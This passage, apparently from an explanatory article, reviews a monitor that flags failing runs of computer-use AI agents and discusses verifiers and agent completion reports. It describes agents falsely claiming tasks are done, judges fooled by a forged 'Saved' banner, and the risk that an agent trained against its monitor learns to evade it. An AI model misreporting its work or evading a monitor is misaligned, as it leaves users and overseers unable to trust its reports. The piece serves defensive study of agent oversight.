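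These results include the runs used to set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly refitted the alarm and tested it on successful runs left out of the fitting, it caught 41% of failures with 5.6% false alarms.

Counting tokens works nearly as well as CURA. An alarm that used only the number of tokens caught 34% of failures with 6.9% false alarms, and one that sounded at step 40 did the same. The difference from CURA is about five or six failures. In the held-out test, with false alarms limited to 5%, token counting caught 27% of failures, compared with 24% for CURA. At a limit of 20%, CURA caught 56%, compared with 38% for tokens and 47% for steps.

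Used only to rank finished runs by risk, CURA had an AUROC of 0.828 and the total token count had one of 0.802, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer could reasonably start with a token counter and add the other signals only if they improve results on their own system.

The response to the alarm also has to be useful. Stopping every run at a similar alarm would have cut token use by 28% but lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Kumar and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5 step in when a more sensitive version of the alarm sounded. In new attempts at 70 failed tasks, Opus stepped in on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Of 46 previously successful runs that the alarm had wrongly flagged, eight failed when rerun the same way. The estimated net gain was 15 tasks, or about four percentage points, though ordinary variation between attempts may explain much of it.

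### What the alarm missed

The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that spanned several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of five in the document editor and media player. These numbers are small, but the pattern follows from the alarm's design. An agent that picks the wrong setting, detects no problem and reports completion after eight steps adds little to the running total. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such failures need a separate check when the agent claims completion.

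They also report several signals that didn't work. The probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens predicted failure no better than the length of the run did. For UI-TARS, whose token probabilities they could read in full, the best measure based on those probabilities separated true from false completion claims with an AUROC of 0.687, lower than several measures of behaviour.

A judge model that looked at a single screenshot had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. This judge had to decide whether the current screen violated expectations, not whether the task was complete, so the result doesn't contradict the better scores in *Are We Done Yet?*. The result suggests that a screen can look normal in a run that is failing.

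The alarm is also specific to one agent. When Kumar and colleagues gave the system a stronger planner and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. A developer would need to recalibrate after such a change. Kumar and colleagues also advise against training an agent against its own monitor, since the agent could learn to keep runs short and avoid telltale phrases without failing less often.

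Monitors and judges can be combined. *E-valuator* (2025), which covers agents in general, applies a statistical test to the sequence of scores that a verifier model gives after every step. Such a monitor could respond to a wrong choice even if the agent did not struggle, provided the verifier model detected the error.

### Whether the agent still needs to report

There is a good case for letting an outside check decide whether a task is done, because developers can measure its errors and adjust its threshold, and it doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory of the run. It can also avoid some of the agent's mistakes. In the *VeriCUA* tests, the verifier ran on the same Gemini model as the agents, but it could catch failures they had missed because it read files and databases.

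The benefit of an outside check depends on it using different evidence from the agent. A judge from another company that looks at the same forged "Saved" banner may make the same mistake as the agent, so approval from both is little better evidence of success than approval from one.

A run can pass a good check and still be too uncertain to report as "done". Suppose the agent from the OSWorld audit, whose claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, claims success on a run, and a verifier with *VeriCUA*'s OSWorld error rates passes it. If those rates also hold for this agent's claims, the probability that the run succeeded rises to about 95.5%. With the costs in the shoe example, "done" requires about 97%, so the user should still check.

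The agent can supply information that an outside check may be unable to recover. The log shows which pages the agent opened, so a program can detect some gaps, as Smyth and colleagues did with unread files. But the log may not show that the agent was unsure which of two orders the user meant, or that it guessed a missing date. The agent can disclose this in its report and tell the user what remains unchecked. Agents often leave such things out, which is a reason both to improve their reports and to avoid relying on them alone.

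For many tasks, the agent's closing message is also part of the result. In one run from the Browserbase set, the agent found the names of the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never listed them in its answer. The user had asked for that list, so no outside check could make up for its absence.

A harness can use the agent's report to guide the check without accepting its conclusion. If the agent reports that the return is on the order page and that it didn't confirm the refund method, the verifier can open that page and check the refund method. The verifier should still take its criteria from the user's instruction. Otherwise, an agent that returned the wrong shoes could lead the verifier to a valid return for those shoes, and both would report success.
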